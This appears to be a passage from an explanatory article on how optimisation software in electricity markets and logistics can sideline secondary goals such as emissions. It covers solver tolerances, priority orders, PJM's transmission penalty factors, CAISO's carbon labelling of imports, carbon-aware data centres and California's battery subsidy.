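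The harm from the old value is harder to establish. Hansen argues that 3,500 dollars was too low to bring in every supplier who could help, but also describes MISO's reserve shortages as infrequent and often brief. Other settings also affect price spikes. During a 40-minute shortage on 25 September 2025, prices averaged 3,150 dollars. Milton reports that when the monitor reran the software with a higher minimum for a slower type of reserve, the duration and size of the price spike fell by half.

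### Whether indexing would solve the problem

An operator could index the weight, which means raising it automatically in line with some measure of prices. If the weight and every cost rise by the same proportion, the optimiser chooses the same plan as before. At the depot, a 10 percent increase takes the weight from 80 to 88 euros, above the 82.50 that a tonne now costs, so the optimiser stays with B.

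AEMO indexes the penalties in the Australian dispatch engine by defining each as a multiple of the market price cap, so they rise whenever the cap does and keep their ranking. An airline's cost index is similarly protected against general inflation because it is the ratio of two prices. A fixed index still becomes inaccurate when fuel alone becomes more expensive, as happened in 2026.

The choice of index can determine whether the optimiser switches to A. If consumer prices rise by 3 percent while the depot's costs rise by 10 percent, a weight indexed to consumer prices rises to 82.40 euros, ten cents too low to prevent the switch.

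Indexing MISO's value of lost load to fuel prices would have made things worse, even though fuel is the obvious choice because it is a large part of the cost that the dispatch software minimises. Natural gas at the main US trading hub cost about 7 dollars per million British thermal units in 2007, 2.14 in fall 2024 and 3.27 in fall 2025. An index based on gas would have cut the value of lost load from 3,500 dollars to about 1,100 and then raised it to 1,600 a year later, although losing power had not become cheaper for anyone. The fixed 3,500 dollars had risen relative to fuel prices and fallen only relative to consumer prices and newer estimates of what customers lose, so MISO's case differs from the depot's, where the costs in the formula rose.

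Indexing also preserves any error in the original number. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load for Alberta* estimates roughly 32,000 dollars per megawatt-hour, with a range of about 12,000 to 50,000. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, a much bigger difference than 17 years of inflation made. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) describes how Texas regulators, who were also uncertain, adopted 25,000 dollars as an interim planning value while consultants surveyed customers in 2024. A survey like that can correct a bad starting value, which an index cannot do. An index also would not update the depot's emission factor or reverse a planner's small cuts.

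An index is still useful between reviews, especially if they are many years apart. If MISO leaves the value at 10,000 dollars for another 17 years and inflation follows the same path, it will be worth about 6,600 dollars in today's money. MISO's proposal also kept the old cap on what large users can ask for cutting their consumption in an emergency, but set it at 3,500 dollars, so it no longer depends on the value of lost load.

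## How a goal can be ignored while it is still in the formula

A goal's weight can be up to date and correctly entered and still have no effect on the plan. The software may stop searching too early, or other numbers in the score may outweigh the goal. The goal may rank too low in a priority order, or an earlier program may already have removed the plans that would serve it. With a soft constraint, breaking the rule may worsen the score less than keeping it. Market records from the eastern United States document this last problem well, and early stopping has reportedly caused disputes. The evidence for the other causes comes from arithmetic and simulation.

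### Stopping before the best plan

Large planning problems have too many possible plans for software to check them all. A solver therefore tracks the score of the best plan it has found so far and a bound, which is a score that no plan can beat. It stops when the gap between the two falls below the solver tolerance.

At the depot, with CO2 at 80 euros per tonne, Plan B has the best score, 10,396. A tolerance of 1 percent lets the software stop at a plan that scores up to about 104 euros higher. That makes Plans A and D as acceptable as B, and Plan C misses by four euros. The emissions term is 400 euros for Plan A and 304 for Plan C, so it can change the score by at most 96 euros, less than the tolerance. Cost varies by 200 euros, more than the tolerance, so it still has some influence on the choice.

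Even if the tolerance were tightened to 0.04 percent, the software could still accept plan A, which scores only four euros worse than B but emits 0.8 tonnes more CO2. The tolerance itself doesn't favour cost, since the software could also stop at D, which is cleaner than B. But the search is more likely to end at A if it starts from a plan produced by a cost-only rule of thumb.

A percentage tolerance also grows with costs that no plan can change. If the depot's formula included 10,000 euros of rent and leases, 1 percent would be about 204 euros and all four plans would qualify. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024), an analysis of a US contest for power-grid software, describes a similar effect. The contest's formula calculates market surplus by subtracting the cost of generation from the value of electricity to customers, and customer value is typically 90 to 110 percent of the surplus. The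 gap between plan and bound was usually below 10 percent of the surplus, and frequently below 1 percent, but it was typically between 10 and 1,000 percent of generation cost. The plans may have been better than this suggests, because a bound can be too optimistic. Still, an operator who knows only that a plan is "within 1 percent" can't tell whether the smaller goals influenced it at all.

### How much can vary between near-equal plans

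Operators of US power markets decide each day which power stations to start, a task called unit commitment. Several studies have measured how much other outcomes can vary between schedules with almost the same total cost.

*Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) modelled 17 generating units with demand data from a Californian utility. Schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual units significantly different profits. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) repeated the exercise with 276 units and real offers from the New England market. The older solution method produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.5 and 1.8 percent more than the cheapest one. Each of the eleven changed the earnings of between 109 and 141 units compared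 with the cheapest schedule.

By then US grid operators were moving to mixed-integer programming, a more exact method. The move began in 2005, according to *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018). Sioshansi and colleagues tested this method too. One solution cost only $398 more than the optimum of $8.07 million, yet it raised the price in one hour from $60 to $115 per megawatt-hour. Two units with identical costs and limits were scheduled identically in the optimal solution but differently in all five near-optimal ones.

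US markets make top-up payments to generating units that would otherwise run at a loss, and in this simplified model those payments removed nearly all the differences in earnings. In a fuller model of the New England market, the differences remained, and schedules closer to the optimum didn't reliably make them smaller. One schedule 0.13 percent short of the best value changed units' earnings by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour, while another only 0.06 percent short changed them by 20 cents.

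Solvers have improved since then, but the effect persists. In *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) used a model with 1,011 generators, based on the fleet of PJM, which runs the largest US power market. The first schedule their solver found was within 0.02 percent of the optimum. They then collected 100 schedules within 0.1 percent of the optimum, the tolerance that MISO used. The total cost of these schedules was about $29.5 million and varied by only about $28,000, while customers' payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million. The 100 schedules were not a representative sample, and many were nearly identical, so the range is a poor guide to a typical day.

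Eldridge and colleagues also found that if the market calculates prices as though a power station could be partly switched on, the prices no longer depend on which schedule the software finds. All 100 schedules then led to the same energy payments. But this pricing rule does not change which stations run, so it would not stabilise emissions.

These studies show how much results can vary when the score is nearly fixed. They don't directly test what happens to a secondary objective, because the profit of a particular power station is not a goal in the formulas. Neither Sioshansi's team nor Eldridge's measured emissions, but two schedules that start different power stations can easily differ in emissions too.

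Eldridge and colleagues mention disputes in working markets over cheap renewable generators that the scheduling software left out, although they should have run at the market's prices. They also warn that the software may leave out a small generator because its benefit is smaller than the gap the solver tolerates. In their model, a 0.1 percent tolerance is worth about 29,500 dollars a day. A wind farm that would save the system 10,000 dollars could therefore stay idle while the solver still met its target.

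### Small numbers in a large total

Suppose the depot adds fairness to its formula, measured as the difference in hours between the longest and shortest shift, with a weight of 1. If that difference ranges from one to four hours across the plans, fairness can change the score by at most three points, which is too little to overturn even Plan B's four-euro lead over Plan A.

A goal's share of the score is a poor guide to its influence, because only the part that differs between plans can affect the choice. Emissions make up nearly 4 percent of Plan A's score, but even the cleanest plan emits 3.8 tonnes, so about three-quarters of that amount appears in every plan's score.

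Designers often deal with unequal scales by dividing each goal by its range, the difference between its best and worst values. With equal weights, the depot's 200-euro range in cost then counts as much as its 1.2-tonne range in CO2. This values CO2 at 167 euros per tonne, and the optimiser selects Plan B. The range, however, depends on which plans are on the list. Nobody would choose a Plan E that costs 10,100 euros and emits 9 tonnes, because Plan A is both cheaper and cleaner. But adding Plan E to the list widens the CO2 range to 5.2 tonnes, which lowers the value of CO2 to 38 euros per tonne. The optimiser then switches from Plan B to Plan A, which emits 0.8 tonnes more a day.

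Gurobi sensibly suggests that customers look at the solver's logs when an answer surprises them, but a goal without influence seldom produces a surprising answer, because the plan is still workable and cheap and looks much like yesterday's. Vendors warn about units, which suggests that scaling mistakes happen in practice, but the warnings don't show how often.

### Second place in a priority order

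An emissions goal that ranks below cost only breaks ties between solutions that cost the same, and an operator can end up with this ranking through a default setting. Energy Exemplar explains that in the power-system model PLEXOS, system cost is the default objective and always has the highest priority. The software trades emissions against cost only if the user gives the emissions goal the same priority.

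A designer can let the second goal raise the cost by up to a fixed percentage. At the depot, an allowance of 0.5 percent changes nothing, because Plan B costs 0.6 percent more than A. With an allowance of 0.6 percent the optimiser chooses B, and with 1.5 percent it chooses D, which it would not choose under any weighting.

Early stopping can create such an allowance by accident. Suppose the cost-only search has a tolerance of 1 percent and stops at Plan B. The second search then looks for the cleanest plan that costs no more than 10,060 euros, and keeps B. If the depot later buys a better solver, the first search finds Plan A, which is the correct result under the formula, but the allowance disappears and emissions rise by 0.8 tonnes a day.

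*On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (Sun and Cote, March 2026) proposes using a priority order to account for emissions in power dispatch without raising its cost. The first layer of the method finds the lowest cost of meeting demand, and the second finds the lowest emissions possible at that cost.

Sun and Cote write the two layers as a single problem. Every linear program (a problem whose formula and limits contain only sums and fixed multiples of the variables) has a companion problem called its dual. For the dispatch problem, no solution of the dual can have a value above the lowest possible cost, and the best solution's value equals that cost. They add the dual's variables to the combined problem and require the dispatch to cost no more than the value of the dual solution. Only a cheapest dispatch can meet this requirement, so an ordinary solver can search the cheapest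 dispatches for the cleanest one.

The method also yields a marginal emissions rate for each location, the emissions caused by using one more unit of electricity there. Sun and Cote use these rates to assign emissions to customers, generators, power lines and batteries, and prove that these amounts add up to the total. They also prove that the rates are compatible with existing price incentives. A generator that first maximises its profit, and then minimises its assigned emissions without giving up any profit, has no reason to depart from the operator's dispatch.

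Sun and Cote tried the method on a model of the Texas grid with 385 locations, simulating every hour of a year. Emissions came to 177.7 million tonnes. The marginal emissions rate averaged about 200 kilograms of CO2 per megawatt-hour in the windy north-west and about 450 in the east, where most of the demand is. In the west, extra demand can often draw on wind and solar power that the lines could not have carried east. When they added the batteries that Texas had in 2024, emissions fell to 137 million tonnes.

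That fall of more than 20 percent comes from the batteries, not the second layer, which both simulations used. It may be too large, because the model limits how much energy a battery can hold but not how fast it can charge or discharge. Sun and Cote report no simulation that minimised cost alone, so the saving from choosing the cleanest of the cheapest dispatches is unknown.

The second layer's effect could well be small, because it has nothing to choose from when there is only one cheapest dispatch. Sun and Cote point out that ties are common in models that give every generator of the same type the same cost. In a real market, owners submit their own offers, so exact ties are probably rarer. The method also leaves out the decision to switch power stations on or off, where Eldridge and colleagues found many near-ties, because that decision doesn't fit into a linear program. A market operator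 that already accepts any schedule within 0.1 percent of the cheapest could search among those schedules for the cleanest, though this would take more computing time.

### Options that an earlier stage removed

Many organisations plan in stages, because one large problem would take too long to solve or because different departments make the decisions. Suppose one program at the depot books vans each evening by cost alone, and another plans the routes in the morning with CO2 priced at 80 euros per tonne. Plan A needs three large vans, and the other plans need four smaller ones. If the evening program books the three large vans, Plan A is the only one left by morning. An operator who raises the CO2 price in the morning program to 1,000 euros per tonne will get the same plan and may conclude that no cleaner one exists.

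Power markets work in stages too. They usually decide which power stations to start a day ahead, and set the exact output later. *A Fast Relax-and-Round Approach to Unit Commitment for Data Center Own Generation* (2025) compares two methods for the first stage, using generators modelled on PJM data. Each method started 41 units, and the two selections differed by only one unit:

| | Unit chosen by the standard method | Unit chosen by the faster method |
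|---|---|---|
| Output when running | 7 to 20 MW | 50 to 83 MW |
| Starting price per MWh | $768 | $143 |
| Cost of a cold start | $227 | $5,066 |

If the next stage receives the larger unit, it must take at least 50 megawatts from it for as long as the unit runs, even if a cleaner source could supply the same power. An emissions term in the second formula has no effect on those 50 megawatts. The comparison simulated only cost, so it illustrates how a secondary objective can be ignored in this way but doesn't measure how much that objective suffers.

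### When breaking a limit is cheaper than keeping it

PJM runs the electricity market in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Every power line in it has a limit on how much electricity it may carry. When the flow gets too high, the dispatch software turns down cheap generators on one side of the bottleneck and turns up more expensive ones on the other. If taking one more megawatt off the line would cost more than a set price, called the transmission constraint penalty factor, the software lets the flow exceed the limit.

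A federal transparency rule required PJM to publish its penalties. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2019) lists a default of 2,000 dollars per megawatt-hour for lines within PJM and 1,000 for lines it manages jointly with a neighbouring market. In the day-ahead market the penalty is 30,000 dollars, and PJM uses it only to make sure the software finds a workable schedule.

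The cost of relieving an overloaded line depends on where the generator is. Suppose a generator costs 250 dollars per megawatt-hour more than the power it would replace. If each megawatt it produces takes half a megawatt off the line, relief costs 500 dollars per megawatt and the software uses the generator. If each megawatt takes off only a tenth of a megawatt, relief costs 2,500 dollars, and the software leaves the generator idle and lets the line exceed its limit.

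Until February 2019, people who relied on prices generally couldn't tell when the software had deprioritised a line's limit. When it could not keep a line within its limit, it raised the limit by the amount of the excess, so the price reflected only generators that cost less than the penalty. PJM told FERC that the resulting prices could understate how severe the problem was. Under the revised rules, the penalty sets the cost of congestion on the line, which feeds into local electricity prices.

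The effect on customers is now large enough to measure. According to the *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025) by Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, penalties made up 1.62 dollars of the average price of 31.08 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2023. In 2024 they made up 3.01 dollars of 33.74, and their growth accounted for more than half of the year's price increase. *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), a press release about the monitor's later findings, puts the average price for the first quarter of 2026 at 87.57 dollars, up from 52.20 a year earlier. Penalties contributed 9.73 dollars of that rise.

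These figures are strong evidence that the software regularly allows flows above the limits it is given. They don't show as clearly that lines were physically overloaded, because grid operators sometimes enter a limit below what the line can carry, as MISO's staff did.

As in AEMO's dispatch engine, the relative size of the penalties affects which rule the software breaks first, but so does the location of the generators. Suppose that exceeding a line's limit costs 2,000 dollars per megawatt and running short of reserve costs 1,000, an invented figure, and ignore the cost of fuel. If a reserve generator is located where each megawatt it produces takes one megawatt off the line, the software uses it and runs short of reserve. If it is located where each megawatt takes only 0.4 megawatts off the line, relieving the line by one megawatt uses up 2.5 megawatts of reserve, which costs 2,500 dollars.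 The software then keeps the reserve and exceeds the line's limit. An engineer who compared only the two penalties would expect the software to stay within the line's limit in both cases.

During the 2019 case, Monitoring Analytics argued that PJM should consider its reserve penalties when setting the line penalties, because the software trades one off against the other. FERC did not require this. It judged that penalties based on past experience were high enough to make the software use every available generator, but it encouraged PJM to keep improving its method.

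A penalty that sets prices can also be high when nobody can respond to it. In 2022, PJM was rebuilding a line that served the Northern Neck, a peninsula in Virginia, and there weren't enough local generators to keep the remaining lines within their limits. The penalty could have produced prices of 2,000 dollars for up to two years, and PJM expected no response to them. PJM (2022) proposed adjusting the line limit in the software so that the offers of the generators in use would set the price. In effect, this openly brought back the old practice in one place. FERC suspended the penalty there in February.

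One commissioner, James Danly, dissented, describing the penalty as a way to send the market appropriate signals (Danly, 2022, *Commissioner James Danly Statement*). In a second dissent in May, he pointed out that new wires on an existing line had ended the congestion by mid-March, although FERC had dismissed that solution as too speculative. The repair came within four weeks of the suspension, so we can't tell from this episode whether two years of high prices would have achieved anything. An energy trading firm challenged the suspension in court and lost (Justia, 2023, *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC*). FERC has since allowed PJM to reduce the penalty during other grid upgrades, where PJM argued that it punishes customers without any benefit (Leith-Yessian, 2023, *FERC Approves PJM Proposal to Reduce Congestion Penalty During Grid Upgrades*).

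## How a power market met a carbon charge without an equal cut in emissions

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an optimiser, this problem is called proxy exploitation. The term representing the goal does affect the chosen plan, unlike in silent deprioritisation, but not in the way its designers hoped. One well-documented case comes from an electricity market that serves much of the western United States.

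The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, also operates the Western Energy Imbalance Market. Grid operators across the West use it to trade power shortly before they need it, and every few minutes its software picks the cheapest plants to meet their combined demand. CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026) puts the savings since 2014 at 8.24 billion dollars. The market now covers 22 grid areas in 11 states and 80 percent of the demand on the western grid.

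Only two of those states, California and Washington, put a price on carbon. California caps total emissions and makes companies hand over an allowance for each tonne they emit. The cap also covers imported power, so that utilities can't avoid it by buying from plants just across the border. Allowances cost an average of $29.89 a tonne in 2025, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). That adds about $12.70 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a fairly efficient gas plant.

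### Labelling the power

Power from different plants mixes on the wires, so nobody can trace an imported megawatt-hour to its source. The market uses a label instead. The owner of a plant outside California can submit a second bid alongside the price of its energy, to cover the carbon charge it would owe if the software deemed its power delivered to California. In simplified form, and leaving out the usual limits on demand and power lines, the software solves

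minimise c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + …, subject to a₁ + a₂ + … = T and aᵢ ≤ gᵢ for every plant i.

Here gᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is its energy price, aᵢ is the part of its output that gets the California label, and bᵢ is its carbon bid. T is the amount of power California takes from the market.

The software can reduce the carbon terms by running cleaner plants, which usually costs money, or by moving the label at no cost to a cleaner plant that is already running. Gilbert (2024) explains in the CAISO paper *Greenhouse Gas* that the design only determines whether a plant that runs gets the label, not which plant serves which customers.

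Suppose a hydropower plant outside California is generating 200 megawatts for its own region, and California needs another 200. A gas plant in the same region offers power at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, and one in California offers it at 48 dollars, including its own carbon cost. These prices are invented. Both gas plants emit 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the rate that California assumes for imports of unknown origin. If the outside gas plant had to pay for its carbon, its power would cost

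40 + 0.428 × 29.89 = 52.79 dollars,

and the Californian plant would run. Instead, the software labels the hydropower as California's, at no carbon charge, and runs the outside gas plant for the hydropower plant's former customers. About 86 tonnes an hour (200 × 0.428) escape the charge.

Market specialists call this secondary dispatch. Its effect on emissions depends on which plants run. In the example, one gas plant replaces another with the same emissions, so the total does not change. If the outside plant burned coal and emitted 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, emissions would rise by 74 tonnes an hour. If the hydropower plant instead raised its output by 200 megawatts to supply California, no other plant would have to fill in, and emissions would fall by 86 tonnes an hour. The label on California's power would be the same in all three cases.

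Owners of clean plants have good reason to seek the label, because every labelled plant receives the carbon bid of the most expensive one needed. In the market's 15-minute trading, that payment averaged $12.78 per megawatt-hour in 2025, almost exactly what an efficient gas plant would owe for its carbon. A hydropower plant owes nothing, so the owner in the example would keep about $2,560 an hour.

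In 2025, hydropower made up 51 percent of the labelled power and gas 35 percent. These shares do not show how much secondary dispatch took place, because the Northwest has a great deal of hydropower and some of those plants may well have raised their output to supply California.

### A limit on the label

CAISO tightened the rule in November 2018. Before the market runs, each plant has a base schedule of its planned output. The software can now label only the difference between that schedule and the highest output the plant offers to the market. A hydropower plant that has a base schedule of 200 megawatts and offers no more than that can't get the label, which rules out the simplest version of the example.

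The limit fails when a base schedule understates what the plant would have generated anyway. Suppose the owner schedules 120 megawatts and offers up to 200, and the market would have used all 200 outside California because hydropower is cheap. The software can still assign the 80 megawatts above the schedule to California, and 34 tonnes of emissions an hour go uncharged.

The limit can also restrict trade, because California can't import more through the market once no more power is eligible for the label. The carbon payment can then rise above every accepted bid. The highest payment in 2025 was 76 dollars per megawatt-hour. For power at the default emission rate, that equals 178 dollars per tonne, about six times the price of an allowance.

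### What the regulator counts

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs the state's carbon programme. In 2015 it found that the market's design did not account for all the emissions caused by California's imports. It now publishes an annual estimate of the shortfall, called outstanding emissions. CARB's *EIM Outstanding Emissions* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Outstanding emissions (thousand tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
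|---|---|
| 2016 | 527 |
| 2017 | 664 |
| 2018 | 1,072 |
| 2019 | 550 |
| 2020 | 978 |
| 2021 | 1,284 |
| 2022 | 1,202 |
| 2023 | 1,095 |
| 2024 | 1,067 |

In outline, California's reporting rules calculate the shortfall as

0.428 × imports through the market − emissions reported for the labelled plants.

If all the labelled plants were hydropower, the second term would be zero and every imported megawatt-hour would add 0.428 tonnes. The 2024 figure is equivalent to about 2.5 million megawatt-hours of zero-emission power, or an average of 284 megawatts over the year.

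Outstanding emissions halved in 2019, the first full year of the limit on labels, which suggests that the limit helped. They then more than doubled by 2021. Seattle's utility and a large one in Arizona joined the market in 2020, and several more followed in 2021, so part of the increase may reflect a bigger market. Hydropower also varies with rain and snow, which makes it hard to tell how much of any single year's change the limit caused.

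These figures are accounting estimates, because nobody can observe which plant would have run without California's demand. They are too high when a hydropower plant generates extra power for California, since the formula assigns that power a gas plant's emissions rate, and too low when a coal plant replaces power sent to California, since coal emits more than gas.

The error could be large. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, simulated a year on the western grid and calculated marginal emissions rates by location. The rate averaged about 90 kilograms per megawatt-hour in the Pacific Northwest and Montana, where spare hydropower and wind often meet extra demand. It averaged about 710 in the mountain states further south and east, which have many coal plants. At those rates, replacing 200 megawatts that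 had served local customers would add 18 tonnes an hour in the Northwest and 142 in the mountain states, compared with the 86 that California's default rate implies.

Powerex, which sells hydropower into these markets, argues that the problem is larger than officially reported. It has a commercial interest, since stricter rules would probably make power from a known clean source more valuable. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring lists Powerex's share of the labelled power as 0 percent in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, so the company apparently earned little or nothing from the existing rules. Powerex could still be right, particularly about hours when coal plants fill the gap, but the yearly totals aren't enough to tell.

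### Paying for the shortfall afterwards

CARB compensates for outstanding emissions by retiring allowances so that nobody can use them. For 2016 to March 2019, it retired allowances that had gone unsold at auction for more than two years. This may have had little immediate effect, because companies had not wanted to buy them. Since April 2019, CARB has taken the allowances from the free allocations of utilities that buy power through the market. At the average 2024 price of $38.09 per allowance, the 2024 shortfall was worth about $41 million.

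If the cap is tight enough to make companies cut emissions, retiring a million allowances forces them to cut a million tonnes somewhere else. But retiring them doesn't change the market software. By the time CARB calculates the shortfall, the plants have run, and next year's formula still puts no charge on a gas plant that fills in for relabelled hydropower. The utilities pay for the shortfall as a group, so no purchase is charged for the emissions it caused.

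### Two estimates that measure different things

CAISO estimates that the market has helped its members avoid more than 1.15 million tonnes of CO2 since 2014, partly because renewable power displaces more expensive generation. CARB's outstanding emissions for 2016 to 2024 total 8.4 million tonnes. The difference between the two figures, more than 7 million tonnes, does not measure how much CO2 the market has added to the atmosphere.

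CAISO compares the West as it is with the West without the market. CARB compares the emissions importers reported with what they would have reported at the default rate. CARB's figure therefore includes power that would have caused the same emissions without the market. It also covers only California's imports, while CAISO's covers trade among all members.

The same event can raise both figures. Suppose California sends 200 megawatts of surplus solar power north at noon, which lets a hydropower plant there save its water. In the evening the plant uses that water to send 200 megawatts back, so a Californian gas plant can stay off. The trade uses solar power that would otherwise have been wasted, and CAISO can count the avoided emissions. CARB's formula still adds 86 tonnes for each hour of the evening import, because the hydropower plant reports no emissions.

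To find the market's effect on emissions, researchers would have to simulate the western grid with and without the market, using the same weather, demand and plants. To isolate the effect of the label, they would also need a simulation in which the software charged each import for the emissions it actually caused.

### Extending the label to day-ahead trading

The imbalance market handles only last-minute adjustments. CAISO scheduled its Extended Day-Ahead Market to launch in 2026 and cover day-ahead trading, which accounts for most power sales. A flaw in the label could therefore affect far more electricity there.

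According to *Enhancing GHG Accounting and Dispatch Support in CAISO and SPP Markets+* (Lam, 2025), the new design also handles several carbon prices at once. In 2025 the software applied only California's charge to imports, although Washington's allowances cost about twice as much, at 61.43 dollars a tonne. With both charges in the formula, the software can also save money by relabelling imports between the two states. Suppose each state imports one megawatt-hour, one from hydropower and the other from gas at the default emissions rate. The total carbon charge is 12.79 dollars if Washington gets the hydropower and 26.29 dollars if California does. Other things being equal, the software will assign the hydropower to Washington, but emissions will be the same either way.

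States without a carbon price could have the dirtiest power labelled as theirs. Oregon requires its largest private utilities to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2030, but it has no carbon price for the software to include. Gilbert reports a concern among market participants that clean plants without long-term contracts will get the label for a state with a carbon price, leaving dirtier plants to supply everyone else. Plants in the grid area of Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, provided between 7 and 12 percent of California's labelled power in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A utility worried about its target could fix the output of its clean plants in advance instead of offering them to the market, but it would give up some of the savings the market provides.

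The Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy group, proposed a hard limit on the emissions of a state's imports. Power from a specific plant would count only if someone in the state had a contract for it, which would greatly restrict how the software could relabel power. Oregon has asked for a solution within the market by 2030. CAISO has started with a proposal for after-the-fact reports, which would subtract labelled power from its owner's account so that two states could not both claim it. The reports would make the accounts clearer but would not change which plants run.

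California is also revising its estimate. Draft rules from CARB in April 2026 use the broader term "CAISO Markets Outstanding Emissions". In March, Sacramento's municipal utility, SMUD (2026), had asked for a way to correct past figures when accounting errors are found. In later comments, SMUD supported changing how "committed capacity" is treated, which it expected to improve the estimates, but it listed correction mechanisms among the unresolved issues.

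### Average and marginal emissions in carbon-aware computing

Some data-centre operators try to run work at times and places where electricity is cleaner, a practice called carbon-aware computing. An automatic scheduler needs a measure of how clean the power is. This can be the average emissions rate, which is the grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it generates, or the marginal rate, which is the change in emissions from one more unit of electricity.

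In Lam's example, wind supplies 25 percent of a day's power, gas 50 percent and oil 25 percent. The average emissions rate is about 420 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Wind runs whenever it can, so extra demand falls on the oil plant in half the hours and on the gas plant in the rest. The marginal rate therefore averages about 635 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

A scheduler that uses average emissions rates can increase emissions. Suppose a northern region with plenty of hydropower averages 100 kilograms per megawatt-hour, but its dams are already at full output, so a gas plant emitting 450 meets any extra demand. A southern region averages 400 but wastes some of its solar power at noon. Moving 100 megawatt-hours of computing from south to north at noon lowers the data centre's reported emissions by 30 tonnes and raises actual emissions by 45. The difference between average emissions and those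 caused by a change in demand also matters for batteries, as California's battery subsidy showed.

In the western grid that Cote and Sun simulated, the average emission rate was about 202 kilograms per megawatt-hour. The marginal rate was higher, at about 672, because coal or gas plants usually met extra demand. A data centre that added 100 megawatt-hours of demand would report about 20 tonnes of emissions using the average rate but cause about 67.

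The average rate is still useful for dividing up existing emissions. The plants in the simulation emitted 126 million tonnes, but if all customers used the marginal rate, their reported emissions would total 419 million. Cote and Sun reconcile the two totals by adding accounts for generators and power lines, most of which are credits. A company therefore needs one number to work out its share of the total and another to decide where to build.

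Cote and Sun also tested how well marginal rates guide decisions. They simulated putting data centres of 100 and 200 megawatts in different places, moving work between them and adding renewable plants. They report that the rates predicted the change in emissions with over 85 percent accuracy. Larger moves could be harder to predict, because they can change which plant meets the extra demand.

### Swapping contracts instead of power stations

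Companies also lower their reported emissions by signing contracts with clean generators. Chen, Nematkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation*, show that these contracts can fail to cut total emissions, much as California's label can. Suppose a data centre buys 10 megawatt-hours from a coal plant and a town buys 10 from a wind farm. If they swap contracts, the data centre's reported emissions fall, but both plants generate as much as before, so total emissions stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their model's assumptions, the market determines how much each plant generates, but not necessarily which customer buys from which plant.

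They then simulated one hour on a small test grid. A large data-centre operator had 285 megawatts of AI work, about a tenth of the grid's usual demand. It could do the work itself or rent capacity at three small data centres next to renewable plants that would otherwise have wasted some of their output. The operator minimised a weighted sum of cost and emissions, with either cost or emissions weighted at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The small data centres disclosed their emissions before the operator allocated the work in some runs and afterwards in others.

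| Disclosure | Greater weight on | Operator's cost (dollars) | Emissions attributed to its work (tonnes) | Emissions of the whole grid (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards | Cost | 72,000 | 39.6 | 1,362.8 |
| Afterwards | Emissions | 150,300 | 43.2 | 1,362.8 |
| Beforehand | Cost | 71,900 | 39.0 | 1,370.4 |
| Beforehand | Emissions | 128,000 | 35.9 | 1,361.5 |

When disclosure came afterwards, shifting the weight to emissions doubled the operator's cost without changing the grid's emissions, because the operator could not tell the small data centres apart. With the greater weight on emissions, early disclosure lowered attributed emissions by 17 percent, or 7.3 tonnes, but lowered the grid's emissions by only 1.3 tonnes, or less than 0.1 percent.

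When disclosure came first, shifting the weight from cost to emissions did reduce the grid's emissions, by 8.9 tonnes. It cost the operator an extra 56,000 dollars, or about 6,300 dollars per tonne. Some of that money was rent for the small data centres, so the cost to society would be lower. An operator looking only at its own bill and its own attributed emissions would see neither the cost per tonne nor the cost to society.

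The operator's choice mattered more when contracts required other customers to keep at least 90 percent of their existing purchases from each supplier, because the operator could no longer take over their clean power so easily. With enough weight on emissions, the grid's total then fell 2 to 5 percent below its maximum of 1,370 tonnes. These effects could be quite different in size on a real grid, and the swapping argument applies only to power from existing plants. A contract can lower emissions if it gets a wind farm built that would not have gone ahead otherwise.

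## How batteries raised emissions when only the bill was optimised

California subsidises batteries for homes and businesses through its Self-Generation Incentive Program. By law, the programme can pay only for equipment that reduces greenhouse gas emissions. But the software that ran the batteries mostly optimised for a lower electricity bill for the owner, and its formula had no term for emissions.

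In 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees the programme, tried to protect the emissions goal by setting a minimum round-trip efficiency. This is the electricity a battery gives back divided by the electricity it takes in. According to the CPUC's *Self-Generation Incentive Program Greenhouse Gas Staff Proposal* (2018), the rule rested on the implicit assumption that electricity tariffs would lead owners to charge when the grid was clean and discharge when it was dirty. The CPUC was therefore using efficiency as a proxy for emissions, a proxy its staff later called "imperfect".

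### Why a battery can raise emissions

A battery causes emissions when it charges and avoids them when it discharges. The amounts depend on the grid's marginal emissions rate at the time. Let η be the battery's efficiency, e₁ the rate when it charges and e₂ the rate when it discharges. Delivering one kilowatt-hour (kWh) takes 1/η kWh of charging, so it changes emissions by

e₁ / η − e₂.

Suppose a battery with an efficiency of 85 percent charges when the grid's emissions rate is 0.40 kilograms of CO2 per kWh and discharges when it is 0.42. To deliver 1 kWh, the battery must charge with about 1.18 kWh, which causes 0.47 kilograms of CO2. Discharging avoids only 0.42 kilograms, so emissions rise by 0.05 kilograms even though the battery charged in the cleaner hour. To reduce emissions, it would have to charge when the emissions rate is below 0.357.

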